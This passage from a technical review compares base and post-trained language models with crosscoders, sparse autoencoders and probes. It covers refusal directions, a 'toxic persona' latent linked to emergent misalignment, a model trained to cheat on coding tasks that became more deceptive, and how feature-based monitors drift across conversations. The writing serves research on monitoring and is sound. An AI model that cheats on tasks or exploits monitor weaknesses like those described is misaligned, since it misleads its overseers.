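The first is complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept adds a component of length 1 to the chat model's activation and one of length 0.2 to the base model's, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. The penalty shortens each component by $\lambda/2$, or 0.25, but not below zero. The crosscoder therefore reconstructs 0.75 of the chat component and none of the base component. The latent appears to be chat-only, and the base model's 0.2 becomes part of the reconstruction error.

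The other is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder represents the same concept with a different latent for each model. If the concept is equally strong in both, a shared latent with two vectors of length 1 has a penalty proportional to 1 + 1. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent that always fire together give the same total penalty and the same reconstruction. The loss therefore doesn't favor the shared latent, although the pair takes up an extra place in the dictionary. Minder and colleagues found pairs of chat-only and base-only latents whose directions had a cosine similarity of 1.

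They developed a test called latent scaling to detect both problems. For each chat-only latent, it finds the multiple $\beta$ of the latent's chat contribution that best fits a target $y$:

$$\min_\beta \sum_i \lVert \beta f_j(x_i)\,d_j^{\text{chat}} - y_i\rVert^2$$

The test computes $\beta$ with the base model's reconstruction error as the target, then with the chat model's, and divides the first by the second. A high ratio suggests shrinkage, because the base error still contains the missing concept. The same calculation on the two reconstructions detects decoupling. The researchers counted a latent as truly chat-specific if its error ratio was below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio was below 0.5.

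They applied the test to a crosscoder for the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. It had 3,176 latents that looked chat-only because their base vectors were at most about a fifth as long as their chat vectors. Most of them failed the test.

A crosscoder with BatchTopK, which keeps the strongest latents across a batch of tokens instead of penalizing decoder length, did much better. It had fewer chat-only latents, but most of them passed. When the researchers compared the original 3,176 latents with 3,176 BatchTopK latents chosen for their high relative norms, more of the BatchTopK latents were chat-specific at every threshold. Counts of "new" features from crosscoders with the original loss are therefore probably too high.

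The chat-only latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder were easy to interpret. Some fired on particular kinds of requests the model refuses, and others on false statements by the user or questions about the model's own experiences. But 40% of them fired mainly on the markers that separate turns in a chat. The base model had probably seen few of these markers, so some latents may reflect the chat format more than a new concept. Minder and colleagues also acknowledge that, even with BatchTopK, their crosscoder still can't distinguish a new latent from an old one that fires in new places.

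Exclusive latents can also be hard to label. In the Claude comparison, they fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many fired in unrelated contexts. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues attribute this to competition for space in the dictionary. A shared latent reduces the error for two models, so an exclusive latent has to be useful on more text to be included. They got clearer exclusive latents by designating about 10,000 of 250,000 latents as shared and giving those shared latents a lower penalty.

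The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder from *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) instead reserves some latents for each model in advance, so researchers choose the number of exclusive latents rather than measuring it. The reserved latents may also miss some of what is specific to a model. In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) trained 36 such crosscoders on Qwen2.5-3B and a version trained with RL to use software tools. The base model never named the right tool on its own. When the researchers replaced its activations with the crosscoders' reconstructions, it did so 6.1% of the time on average. The latents reserved for the RL model can't affect the base model's reconstruction, so the shared latents must have contained some of the information about tool use.

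Crosscoders can also miss real changes. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) write in *Delta-Crosscoder* that fine-tuning on a narrow topic changes activations so little that a crosscoder uses nearly all its capacity on what the models share. They added a loss term for the difference between the two models' activations. They also had each model answer 100,000 prompts and ran both models on both sets of answers, which helps separate a change in the text from a change in the model.

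### Reused features or new ones

Researchers disagree about whether post-training mostly reuses existing features or creates new ones, probably in part because they use different methods. A frozen base SAE can represent a change only with its old latents, while a crosscoder may represent an old feature in a new context as a new latent.

Galichin and colleagues argue for reuse. They propose that post-training mainly causes feature drift, a change in when and how strongly existing latents fire. Besides measuring reconstruction, they ran the same pretraining text through base and chat models and selected the tokens on which the two activations had a cosine below 0.9. These made up about 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer. On these tokens they calculated an explained ratio (ER) and an intersection ratio (IR):

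$$\text{ER}=\frac{\lVert x_{\text{chat}}-\hat{x}_{\text{chat}}\rVert^2}{\lVert x_{\text{chat}}-x_{\text{base}}\rVert^2},\qquad \text{IR}=\frac{|A_{\text{base}}\cap A_{\text{chat}}|}{|A_{\text{base}}\cup A_{\text{chat}}|}$$

Here $\hat{x}_{\text{chat}}$ is the base SAE's reconstruction of the chat activation, and $A$ is the set of latents that fire in each model. ER was between 0.3 and 0.7, so the reconstruction was closer to the chat activation than the base model's own activation was. IR was between 0.1 and 0.5. Since exactly 100 latents fire on each token, the two models shared about 18 to 67 of them. Galichin and colleagues conclude that the base dictionary can describe the chat model, but with different latents firing.

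The explained ratio (ER) is weak evidence for this. If two activations have a cosine below 0.9, the squared distance between them is at least 19% of the chat activation's squared length. An SAE whose squared error is 10% of that length would therefore have an ER of at most 0.53, so a low ER is mostly further evidence that the SAE reconstructs chat activations well. A dictionary of 65,536 directions might also approximate a new direction by combining old ones.

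The intersection ratio is more informative because it shows that many of the latents that fire on the same text differ before and after post-training. But the researchers selected tokens whose activations differed, so some difference was inevitable. Small changes can also push latents above or below the TopK cut-off.

If a latent is labeled with a property of the text and its activation on identical passages changes systematically after post-training, its meaning has changed. The intersection ratio can't identify such latents because it counts all latents together and includes random turnover.

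### The refusal case

Galichin and colleagues' main example is refusal in Gemma 2 2B. They calculated the refusal direction from the chat model's activations on harmful and harmless instructions. They then found the base-SAE latents that responded most strongly to harmful instructions compared with harmless ones, first in the base model and then in the chat model. Finally, they combined the decoder directions of each set to match the refusal direction as closely as possible:

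| Number of latents | Cosine, latents chosen in the base model | Cosine, latents chosen in the chat model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| 64 | 0.34 | 0.51 |

Only 5 of the 64 latents were the same in both sets. Galichin and colleagues infer that post-training built refusal from features that had previously responded to other things.

A cosine of 0.51 means that the 64 latents account for about 26% of the refusal direction's squared length, compared with about 3% for 64 random directions in this model. There are at least three possible explanations for the other 74%. Post-training may have created a new direction. The direction may have existed in the base model, but the SAE may not have learned it because harmful instructions are rare in pretraining text. Or refusal may be spread over many more than 64 latents. Kissane and colleagues found earlier that more than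 32 latents from a web-text SAE were needed to match one latent from a chat SAE, which is consistent with any of these explanations. Repeating the analysis with a base-model SAE trained on chats would help test the second.

The small overlap doesn't settle the question either, because we would expect it both if old features had taken on a new role and if the SAE were using a different mixture of old latents to approximate a new direction. The text also differed slightly between the two models. Galichin and colleagues measured the chat model at the last token of its chat format and the base model at a line break after the instruction. Comparing harmful with harmless instructions removes some of the effect of this difference, but perhaps not all of it.

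The interventions support reuse better. Removing the combined direction from the chat model reduced the share of safe responses to harmful instructions from 100% to about 10%, as much as removing the true refusal direction did. Adding it made the model refuse about half of harmless requests. The direction built from the base model's latents had much weaker effects. So the 26% includes something important for refusal, although we can't tell from this whether the rest is new.

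The latents' new response to harmful instructions is a change in meaning only if it makes their labels wrong. A latent labeled "about to refuse" should fire more in a model that refuses more, but if one labeled "weapons" now fires on requests for medical fraud, its label has become wrong. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to label the latents on base text and then test each label in both models.

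On balance, the evidence suggests that post-training reuses much of what the base model already represents, but it does not show that safety-relevant behavior such as refusal consists entirely of old features. Reuse can be more troublesome than new features for someone who relies on labels, because a new direction has no label, while a repurposed latent keeps its old one, which may now be misleading.

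### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

The type of post-training affects how much changes. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B with either SFT or RL on the same data. They then trained a crosscoder on each base model and each tuned version.

In every comparison, most latents were shared. After SFT, a substantial number had relative norms above 0.8 or close to 0, while after RL very few were near either extreme. A crosscoder trained on the base, SFT and RL models together gave a similar result. This difference is plausible because SFT taught the models to imitate another model's full written reasoning, while RL rewarded only correct final answers.

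But these crosscoders used the original loss, which causes shrinkage and decoupling. The comparison between SFT and RL is more reliable than the absolute counts because both used the same loss. Still, shrinkage can make a large change in strength look like a new feature. If SFT makes an existing concept five times as strong, the crosscoder may classify it as exclusive to the SFT model. The result therefore supports the claim that SFT changes representations more than RL does, but it is weaker evidence that SFT creates more features.

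Shi and colleagues also examined when the changes occurred. At five points during training, they trained crosscoders and listed the 50 latents most specific to the tuned model. Many of the same latents were on the SFT lists from early in training, whereas successive RL lists had almost nothing in common until near the end. They conclude that SFT establishes its features early, while RL keeps changing which features matter.

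That conclusion is doubtful because they trained each crosscoder separately. As they point out elsewhere, latents with the same index in separately trained crosscoders need not correspond. The overlap for SFT suggests that they did correspond to some extent, perhaps because the crosscoders began with the same random weights. Even so, the RL result could simply mean that RL makes few latents clearly specific to the tuned model. The top 50 would then be a nearly arbitrary selection from many similar ones, and would differ each time.

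Relative norms measure how much a latent contributes to each model, so none of this shows whether labels remained accurate. Another experiment by Shi and colleagues comes closer to measuring a change in use. They looked for latents that were more active in the RL model than in the base model on questions that only the RL model answered correctly, and found 50 for Qwen3-4B and 16 for Qwen2.5-7B. Amplifying these latents let the base models answer between 13% and 56% of the questions, depending on the test. The researchers conclude that the base models already had the necessary knowledge but did not use it. However, the base models had originally answered all these questions incorrectly, and several tests have four options per question. Random guessing would get about a quarter of those right, so only the larger gains are persuasive.

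### Six ways to train on preferences

Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, compared six algorithms that train models on judgments of which answers are better:

- Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) are forms of RL.
- Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO) and Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO) learn directly from pairs of better and worse answers.
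- Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) learns from single answers marked as good or bad.

They applied each to three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to distinguish preferred from rejected answers using the model's activations. The table gives its accuracy at the best layer:

| | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B | SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 84% | 89% | 77% |
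| KTO | 96% | 97% | 92% |
| GRPO | 95% | 95% | 82% |
| PPO | 85% | 89% | 77% |
| SimPO | 85% | 89% | 77% |
| DPO | 80% | 85% | 77% |
| ORPO | 79% | 85% | 77% |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that KTO and GRPO make preferences easier to read from the activations, while PPO and SimPO have little effect. DPO and ORPO made preferences harder to read in two of the three models. The crosscoder results suggest that DPO does this by rotating shared features and ORPO by weakening them.

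The probe results don't show whether any latent kept its meaning, because the researchers trained a new probe for each model. KTO's high accuracy may also be partly due to the data. For the probes, the researchers seem to have used the version of the preference dataset that matched each algorithm, and KTO's version has a different structure.

To track a latent directly, the researchers applied an SAE from each original model to its six tuned versions. They followed only one "anchor" latent per model, the one with the highest average activation. A latent that fires strongly across many prompts is likely to be fairly generic, and a single latent is weak evidence about a whole dictionary. The anchor fired less after ORPO in Llama and Qwen but not in SmolLM3. ORPO had also badly damaged the Llama model, whose score on a test of conversation and reasoning fell from 6.3 to 2.1 out of 10.

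The SAEs also have problems. The paper gives the dictionary size as 4,096, but the anchors are numbered 15132, 6910 and 10154, so the description can't match the SAEs used. It also states that training used 200,000 tokens in batches of 2,048, which is about 98 steps, fewer than the 100 planned for learning rate warmup.

The crosscoder results are no more reliable. Between 94% and 97% of the latents were dead, meaning they never fired. In 17 of the 18 comparisons, a latent counted as specific to the tuned model if its relative norm was above 0.5, so even a slightly longer vector in the tuned model was enough. Minder and colleagues used a stricter threshold, equivalent to about 0.83.

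The "base" models for Llama and Qwen were instruct versions, which had already been through post-training. The study therefore measures the effect of further preference training on an assistant, not the effect of turning a base model into one. The results give some reason to think that the choice of algorithm matters. But the study did not test whether the anchors' labels remained accurate, so it can't distinguish a change in how the model uses the anchors from a change in what they mean.

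### A label carried over to fine-tuned models

OpenAI researchers have relied on a feature's label after further training of the model. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) examines why fine-tuning GPT-4o on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong car maintenance advice, can make it malicious in unrelated conversations. The researchers trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on pretraining text, applied it to the GPT-4o assistant before and after fine-tuning, and ranked the latents by how much their average activation rose on 44 test prompts.

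The tenth latent in the ranking had the strongest effect on misalignment. In pretraining text, it fired most on toxic speech by morally questionable characters. In chats, it fired on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), especially those that told the model to adopt a persona. The researchers labeled it "toxic persona". Adding its direction to GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from misaligned models made their answers less malicious.

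The change in this latent's activation separated all the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones. The activation also rose when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, while the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned the persona in pretraining and that fine-tuning made it more active, which would mean that the latent kept its meaning even though its use changed.

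The evidence for this is better than in the other studies because the label came from separate text and agreed with the effects of the interventions. But the researchers had searched 2.1 million latents for ones that became more active in misaligned models, so the perfect separation is partly a result of selection. The latent also became more active in a model that was trained to cheat on coding tasks and scored 0% on the main misalignment test. This may have been a correct warning, since the model was more deceptive in other tests. The latent may also have begun to respond to dishonesty more generally, in which case "toxic persona" would no longer be an accurate label.

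A DIF test could help decide between these explanations. If the latent fired more often in the fine-tuned model on replies that raters judged free of a toxic persona, its meaning would probably have changed, unless the persona was already influencing the model without showing in the text.

A follow-up study, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), used a comparison that cancels out changes caused only by the subject of the fine-tuning data, so a latent is less likely to rank highly just because the model has learned to talk about cars. However, the researchers also chose latents partly by their labels, prioritizing descriptions such as jailbreaks or harmful content. If fine-tuning had made a label wrong, this step could have selected the wrong latent or excluded the right one.

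Wang and colleagues expected the model's representations to stay similar enough for an ordinary SAE because their fine-tuning was brief. They suggest that longer training may require a crosscoder. A crosscoder would help if the persona's direction had rotated, but researchers would still need to test the label on rated passages from both models.

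## Separating a real change from noise in the dictionary and the training run

Even a careful comparison of latents before and after post-training can show a change that post-training did not cause. Suppose a researcher trains one SAE on a base model and another on the assistant, and the first SAE's "apology" latent has no counterpart in the second. Post-training may have removed the feature, but SAE training starts from random weights, so the second SAE might have lacked the latent even if the model had stayed the same. The researcher could instead continue training the first SAE on the assistant's activations, but the extra training can itself change the latent. Using the first SAE frozen avoids both problems. However, post-training also involves chance, and another run might have left the latent unchanged.

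The controls are to train several SAEs on the same model, to retrain an SAE on an unchanged model, and to repeat the post-training.

### Two SAEs trained on the same data

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose measured how much an SAE's features depend on the seed that determines its random starting weights. They trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on one component of Pythia-160M, a small open model, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Latents have no natural order, so the researchers paired them across SAEs using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total cosine similarity. They ran it separately on the encoder and decoder directions, and counted a feature as shared only if both matchings chose the same pair and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

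Only 42% of the latents met this standard. The 30% figure mentioned earlier came from SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. Comparing more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched latents slowly. With nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

The unmatched latents had lower interpretability scores on average, but some had good labels. One fired on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its label predicted where it fired with 87% accuracy. The latent paired with it in the other SAE was almost unrelated. The latents that fired least often were the least likely to have counterparts, which is a problem for monitoring rare concepts.

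Agreement was higher between ReLU SAEs than between TopK SAEs, and it fell as dictionaries grew. Paulo and Belrose also learned that Google used one seed for all of Gemma Scope, its public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2. Agreement between those SAEs may therefore reflect their shared starting weights.

More training data makes SAE latents more consistent, but probably not enough to rule out noise from the dictionary. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, the share of latents that matched the reference under the same strict rule rose from 2% to 17% to 29%. For ReLU SAEs, it rose from 28% to 41% to 47%. Reconstruction improved much less, because it was already close to the reference at 5 million tokens.

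These figures come from comparing amounts of training data, not seeds, and the SAEs may have started from the same weights. In two of the paper's three example pairs of matched latents, both have the same index number, which would be very unlikely by chance among thousands of latents. SAEs with different seeds would probably agree less. The paper also proves that more data leads two SAEs to the same dictionary if, among other conditions, the training loss has a single best dictionary and training finds it. Paulo and Belrose's figure of 42% after 8 billion tokens suggests that these conditions often fail in practice.

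Longer training on the same data can also make SAEs from different seeds more similar, even after reconstruction has stopped improving. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs on a tiny transformer that does modular arithmetic. Reconstruction leveled off by the 20th pass through the data, but the similarity between seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 passes. It ended at 0.73, which is 2.44 times the value for random dictionaries (about 0.30). Random dictionaries score this high because each latent is compared with its best match among many. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* recommends reporting every similarity score beside such a baseline. It also reports that some SAEs with limited training seemed to reconstruct well, although their decoder similarity was within 1.5% of the random level.

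A researcher can control for the seed by training several SAEs on the unchanged base model and counting how often a latent reappears. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* estimates each latent's probability of reappearing. Suppose the apology latent reappears in 9 of 10 new base-model SAEs but in none of 5 trained on the assistant with the same text. If we treat 90% as the true rate and the model has not changed, the probability of five misses is 1 in 100,000. If the latent had reappeared in only 4 of the 10, that probability would be about 8%, so its absence would be weak evidence of a change.

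The same study found that stable latents carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable ones may still be important, since a rare latent barely affects average reconstruction or prediction quality.

Scores for whole SAEs have the same problem. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) compared four variants of one SAE design, each trained with three seeds. On several standard benchmarks, a different variant scored best for each seed. Even scoring the same SAE repeatedly gave different results. On one test with an average score of 0.094, two SAEs would have to differ by 0.083 for a single run of each to reliably tell them apart.

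### Comparing whole dictionaries

One-to-one matching handles splitting badly. If a latent in one SAE corresponds to two in another, at most one of the two can be its match, and the other looks new. Suvorikova and colleagues avoid this with optimal transport, a method for finding how to turn one distribution into another with the least total movement.

Each latent gets a weight equal to its share of the dictionary's total energy, where a latent's energy is the average of its squared value, $\mathbb{E}[h_j^2]$. Call the weights $a_j$ in the first SAE and $b_k$ in the second. The cost of moving weight from latent $j$ to latent $k$ depends on their activation similarity:

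$$c_{jk} = 2\,(1-\rho_{\text{act}}(j,k))$$

It is 0 if the latents always fire in proportion and 2 if they never fire together. A transport plan $P$ specifies how much weight goes from each $j$ to each $k$, so its rows must sum to the $a_j$ and its columns to the $b_k$. The researchers choose the plan that minimizes

$$\sum_{j,k} c_{jk}P_{jk} + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,ab^{\top}).$$

The first term is the total cost, which measures how much the dictionaries differ. The second term spreads the weight out slightly, which makes the best plan unique and easier to compute.

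Suppose a latent splits into two equally active pieces and nothing else changes. The plan sends half its weight to each piece. Each piece has an activation similarity of 0.71 with the original, so the cost is 0.59, compared with 2 for a latent that has disappeared. The plan can also show partial correspondence. For example, two SAEs for TinyStories-1M, a tiny story-writing model, each had a latent for "mom" and "dad". The plan sent 99% of the first latent's weight to the second, but this made up only 55% of the second latent's weight.

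The researchers estimate uncertainty with a document bootstrap, resampling whole documents with replacement and recalculating the energies, costs and plan each time. Each draw uses the same documents for every pair of SAEs, because errors in the pairs' costs are correlated. The resulting intervals include uncertainty from the choice of documents, but not from retraining the SAEs.

They used the method to test whether five SAEs for TinyStories-1M, trained with different seeds, disagreed more on some topics than on others. The average cost was 1.028 on stories about animals and 1.054 on stories about families, a difference of 0.026 (95% interval 0.023 to 0.030). About 64% of the difference came from the energies, meaning that family stories relied more on latents the SAEs disagreed about. The other 36% came from the costs, meaning that the firing patterns also agreed less on family stories.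 This split resembles the distinction between a use change and a meaning change, although the method compares latents only with each other, not with a concept.

The seeds contributed more uncertainty than the documents, with a standard error of 0.0038 against 0.0018. Allowing for variation between seeds widened the interval to between 0.016 and 0.037. The result also didn't generalize to GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M or a larger TinyStories model, where all three intervals included zero with ten seeds per model. In a five-seed analysis of GPT-2, the energy and cost effects had opposite signs and partly canceled, so a small total can hide two larger changes.

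Low-energy latents accounted for a disproportionate share of the disagreement. In the three larger models, the latents carrying the top 50% of the energy accounted for 16–29% of the disagreement, while those carrying the bottom 10% accounted for 28–40%. This fits Paulo and Belrose's finding that rarely firing latents are the hardest to reproduce.

The experiments compared SAEs for one unchanged model. To study post-training in the same way, a researcher would need to show that the cost between base and assistant SAEs exceeds the cost between base SAEs trained with different seeds. The absolute cost is not informative, because the spreading term keeps it above zero even between an SAE and itself.

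### Retraining on an unchanged model

Researchers who follow a model through many checkpoints often start each SAE from the previous one. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) does this because activations change gradually, so the new SAE needs less training and its latents are easier to follow. Stage-wise diffing, described on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, similarly fine-tunes one dictionary on new data or a new model. These methods avoid restarting from random weights, but each step still retrains the SAE as well as changing its input.

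The null step measures how far retraining alone moves the latents. A researcher takes the base model's SAE and retrains it with the same recipe, but on activations from the unchanged base model, so any drift must come from the retraining. *Null-step control for SAE feature drift*, the data release for an anonymous paper called *Retraining Is the Confound*, applies this to a model fine-tuned on grade-school mathematics. The release includes SAEs for one sequence of SFT checkpoints and four sequences of RL checkpoints, one of which used shuffled rewards. Its controls include both single null steps, run with many seeds, and chains of seven null steps, since drift can build up over successive retrainings.

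For JumpReLU SAEs at layer 18, the release gives a "share" of 95.1%, or 91.3% after an adjustment for frozen latents, but doesn't define the term. The most natural reading is the drift on the unchanged model divided by the drift on the fine-tuned one, which would mean that retraining alone reproduced more than 90% of the apparent drift. This reading would also explain the adjustment. A latent that never fires doesn't move during training, so it lowers the average drift. If the fine-tuned chain had more such latents than the null chain, the unadjusted share would be too high.

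Even with a share of 95%, fine-tuning could have changed some latents substantially. Suppose the average drift, measured as 1 minus the cosine between old and new directions, is 0.020 in the real chain and 0.019 in the null chain. If the extra 0.001 came entirely from 50 of these SAEs' 7,168 latents, each of the 50 would have an extra drift of about 0.14, which is large. Comparing each latent's drift in the real chain with its own drift over several null steps is therefore better than relying on the average.

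A researcher can avoid the null step by not retraining the SAE between checkpoints. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) trains one SAE per layer on activations pooled from the base model and all the RL checkpoints. It finds small, gradual drift, mostly in a few late-layer features for answer format. Each SAE still comes from one seed, and some of its latents may mainly distinguish the checkpoints.

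Sometimes an SAE has to be retrained because it no longer fits the model. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) studied models trained on their own output for five generations, and the original SAEs fitted each generation worse. Fine-tuning the SAEs restored most of the reconstruction. In the Pythia models, however, probes using only the few best latents still did worse than before, while probes using all the latents did not. The concepts were still there but no longer concentrated in a few latents. A null step would show how much of this change came from fine-tuning the SAE. The error bars in both this study and the null-step release cover repeated SAE fine-tuning but not repeated model training.

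### Rerunning the post-training

Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, measured that missing source of variation. They trained Qwen3-1.7B to call software functions, using SFT, DPO or a short run of GRPO, and repeated each recipe with new seeds. They applied the same frozen base-model SAEs to every version, so the differences could not come from SAE seeds or from retraining the SAEs.

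They summarized each model with a co-activation graph. For 500 passages from the Pile, they recorded which latents fired on the last token at layer 14 and at layer 22. An edge joins a latent $i$ at layer 14 to a latent $j$ at layer 22, and its weight is the average product of their values over the passages (counting only the 2,000 largest products in each passage). The graph keeps the 10,000 heaviest edges. The distance between two graphs with edge sets $E$ and $E'$ is the edge-Jaccard distance:

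$$D = 1-\frac{|E\cap E'|}{|E\cup E'|}$$

A recipe's rerun band is the range of distances between its reruns. A run falls outside the band if it is farther from the base model than any two reruns are from each other.

| Recipe | Distance between reruns | Distance from base | Runs outside the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, 29 steps | 0.034–0.038 | 0.057–0.061 | 5 of 5 |
| DPO, 12 steps | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.034 | 3 of 4 |
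| DPO, 29 steps | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.036 | 1 of 4 |
| DPO, 60 steps | 0.029–0.033 | 0.032–0.037 | 3 of 4 |
| GRPO, 100–300 steps | 0.035–0.039 | 0.034–0.039 | 0 of 5 |

SFT replaced about 290 to 320 of the 10,000 edges, while two SFT runs differed from each other in about 175 to 195. Someone making a single before-and-after comparison would have attributed all 300 or so changes to SFT, although many depended on the seed. SFT's effect was still clear, and it was also outside the noise band on Llama 3.1 8B. DPO's effect was at the edge of its noise band, and GRPO's was inside.

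The DPO counts are fragile because changing the type of GPU used to build the graphs can shift the distance by about as much as changing the seed. In the first analysis, which mixed GPU types, 0, 2 and 4 of the 4 runs fell outside the band at the shortest, middle and longest training lengths. This trend disappeared when the researchers rebuilt all the graphs on one type of GPU, and they withdrew the claim that the effect grew with training.

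The study also uses a matched-base control. It calculates each statistic for both the base model and the trained model, and attributes only the difference to training. In the base model's graph, the top 1% of active layer-22 latents received 42.7% of the total edge weight. The GRPO model's graph was about equally concentrated. Someone looking only at the GRPO model could have mistaken this concentration for an effect of reinforcement learning.

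Passing both controls shows that the graph changed, but it doesn't show that any label is wrong. Most of the weight on the edges that SFT removed was on edges to one generic latent for numbers, whitespace and markup. But the same method works for other statistics, including a latent's recall. Suppose recall on a fixed set of apologies is 80% in the base model and 71%, 74%, 69% and 73% after four runs of the same post-training. The smallest drop is 6 points and the largest gap between runs is 5, so all four drops exceed the variation between runs.

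Repeating the training run shows whether a recipe tends to change a latent. But someone who monitors one particular assistant mainly needs to know whether the latent works in that assistant, because a change caused by an unlucky seed is just as harmful as one caused by the recipe. For that purpose, rating more passages is more useful than repeating the training run.

### Why four reruns are weak evidence

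The SFT runs were, on average, 17.8 standard deviations farther from the base than from each other. This isn't conclusive, because the standard deviation comes from six distances between only four runs. Chen and colleagues prove that if a researcher assumes only that the runs are exchangeable, $k$ reruns can't give a p-value below $1/(k+1)$, however large the effect.

Suppose post-training does nothing beyond what a rerun does, so the base model behaves like one more run. There are then $k+1$ interchangeable checkpoints. Call one of them the odd one out if it is farther from every other checkpoint than any of the others are from each other. Two checkpoints, A and B, can't both be the odd one out. If A is, then for any third checkpoint C, the distance from A to C is greater than the distance from B to C. If B is, the reverse is true. So at most one of the $k+1$ checkpoints can be the odd one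 out, and each is equally likely to be. The probability that it is the base is therefore at most

$$p = \frac{1}{k+1}.$$

With four reruns, this is 1/5, or 0.2. Reaching 0.05 takes 19 reruns, and all of them must fall outside the band. Chen and colleagues later ran SFT 20 times, and all 20 runs fell outside the band, which gives 1/21, or about 0.048.

Comparing two recipes takes fewer runs. At 29 steps, every SFT run was farther from the base than every DPO run. Of the 70 ways to divide eight runs into two groups of four, two separate the groups completely, so the p-value is 2/70, about 0.03. This shows that the two recipes differ, but not which part is responsible, because the SFT recipe also used a learning rate ten times as high as the DPO recipe's.

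The floor of $1/(k+1)$ applies to claims based on ranks alone. Assuming that the distances follow a particular distribution could give a much smaller p-value, but four runs are too few to check that assumption. The size of the SFT effect and its appearance in a second model are better reasons to believe it than the 17.8.

### Inside the band does not mean unchanged

This test did not detect a change from GRPO, even though the GRPO models had improved at calling functions. The runs also differed in length, and one used a different reward. These differences made the band wider than one from seeds alone, so a small effect would have been harder to detect.

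Reruns can also share a change and still fall inside the band. Each GRPO run replaced about 185 edges. If two runs had replaced entirely different edges, they would have differed in about 370, but they differed in only about 190, so roughly half of the changes were common to both. Some were probably edges near the 10,000-edge cut-off, which almost any training could remove, but others could be a consistent effect of GRPO. The exchangeability assumption can't separate these explanations because it treats the base as just another run, although every run started from it.

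To claim that a latent is unchanged, a researcher has to decide in advance how much change is acceptable and then show that the plausible range of change lies within that limit. Suppose the limit is 5 percentage points of recall. If recall is 80% on separate samples of 100 apologies from before and after training, the 90% interval for the difference is about ±9 points, so a loss of more than 5 points is still plausible. With 400 apologies in each sample, the interval is ±4.7 points, just inside the limit. Running the same passages through both models would usually narrow it further.

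*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) applies this approach to models' behavior. One experiment compared a model fine-tuned on 75% harmful examples with one fine-tuned on none. When the models reasoned before answering, their self-interest scores differed by no more than 3 percentage points, within the 5-point limit. For some other fine-tunes, the interval was too wide to rule out a 5-point change, so the study reports only that it detected no change. The 3-point result applies only to the conditions tested. With reasoning turned off, the model trained on harmful examples scored 30 points lower.

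## Testing features across conversations and prompt collections

If a feature responds differently to the same sentence while the model and the dictionary stay the same, the cause must be the surrounding text, not retraining noise. This can happen within one conversation, where a monitor applies the same threshold to the fiftieth message as to the first. It can also happen when a classifier built on one collection of prompts is used on another.

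### A direction for factual answers

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the first case in Gemma 3 27B, an open assistant model from Google, using a probe direction rather than an SAE latent. They wrote yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and balanced them so that "yes" and "no" were correct equally often. They appended each answer in turn, recorded the activation at the answer token, and fitted a logistic regression to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. The regression's score $\phi(q,a)$ measures how far answer $a$ to question $q$ lies along the "factuality" direction.

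To summarize a set of questions, they added up the gaps between the correct answer $a_i^+$ and the incorrect answer $a_i^-$:

$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\right]$$

If the correct answer scores 3 and the incorrect one −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores later become −1 and 2, it adds −3, because the probe now scores the incorrect answer higher. Shifting both scores equally doesn't change the margin. If the original scores both fell by 4, the question would still add 5, but the correct answer would score −1 and a monitor with a threshold of 0 would reject it. A shift of this kind occurred in one of the tested conversations.

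Their first direction failed a simple check in which they told Gemma that it was "opposite day" and gave it two examples of wrong answers. The model's accuracy on general facts fell from 99% to 12%, and the margin on held-out questions became negative. The direction had apparently tracked the answer the model considered appropriate, which is usually the true one. The researchers therefore added opposite-day versions of the questions to the training data, still labeled by the true answers, and refitted the direction so that it had to rank true answers higher even when the model was supposed to give false ones.

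### Generic questions as anchors

Lampinen and colleagues then replayed two conversations produced by other models, as if Gemma had taken part in them. In one, the assistant discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. After various turns, they tested generic questions about science and the model's identity, along with questions about the conversation's topic.

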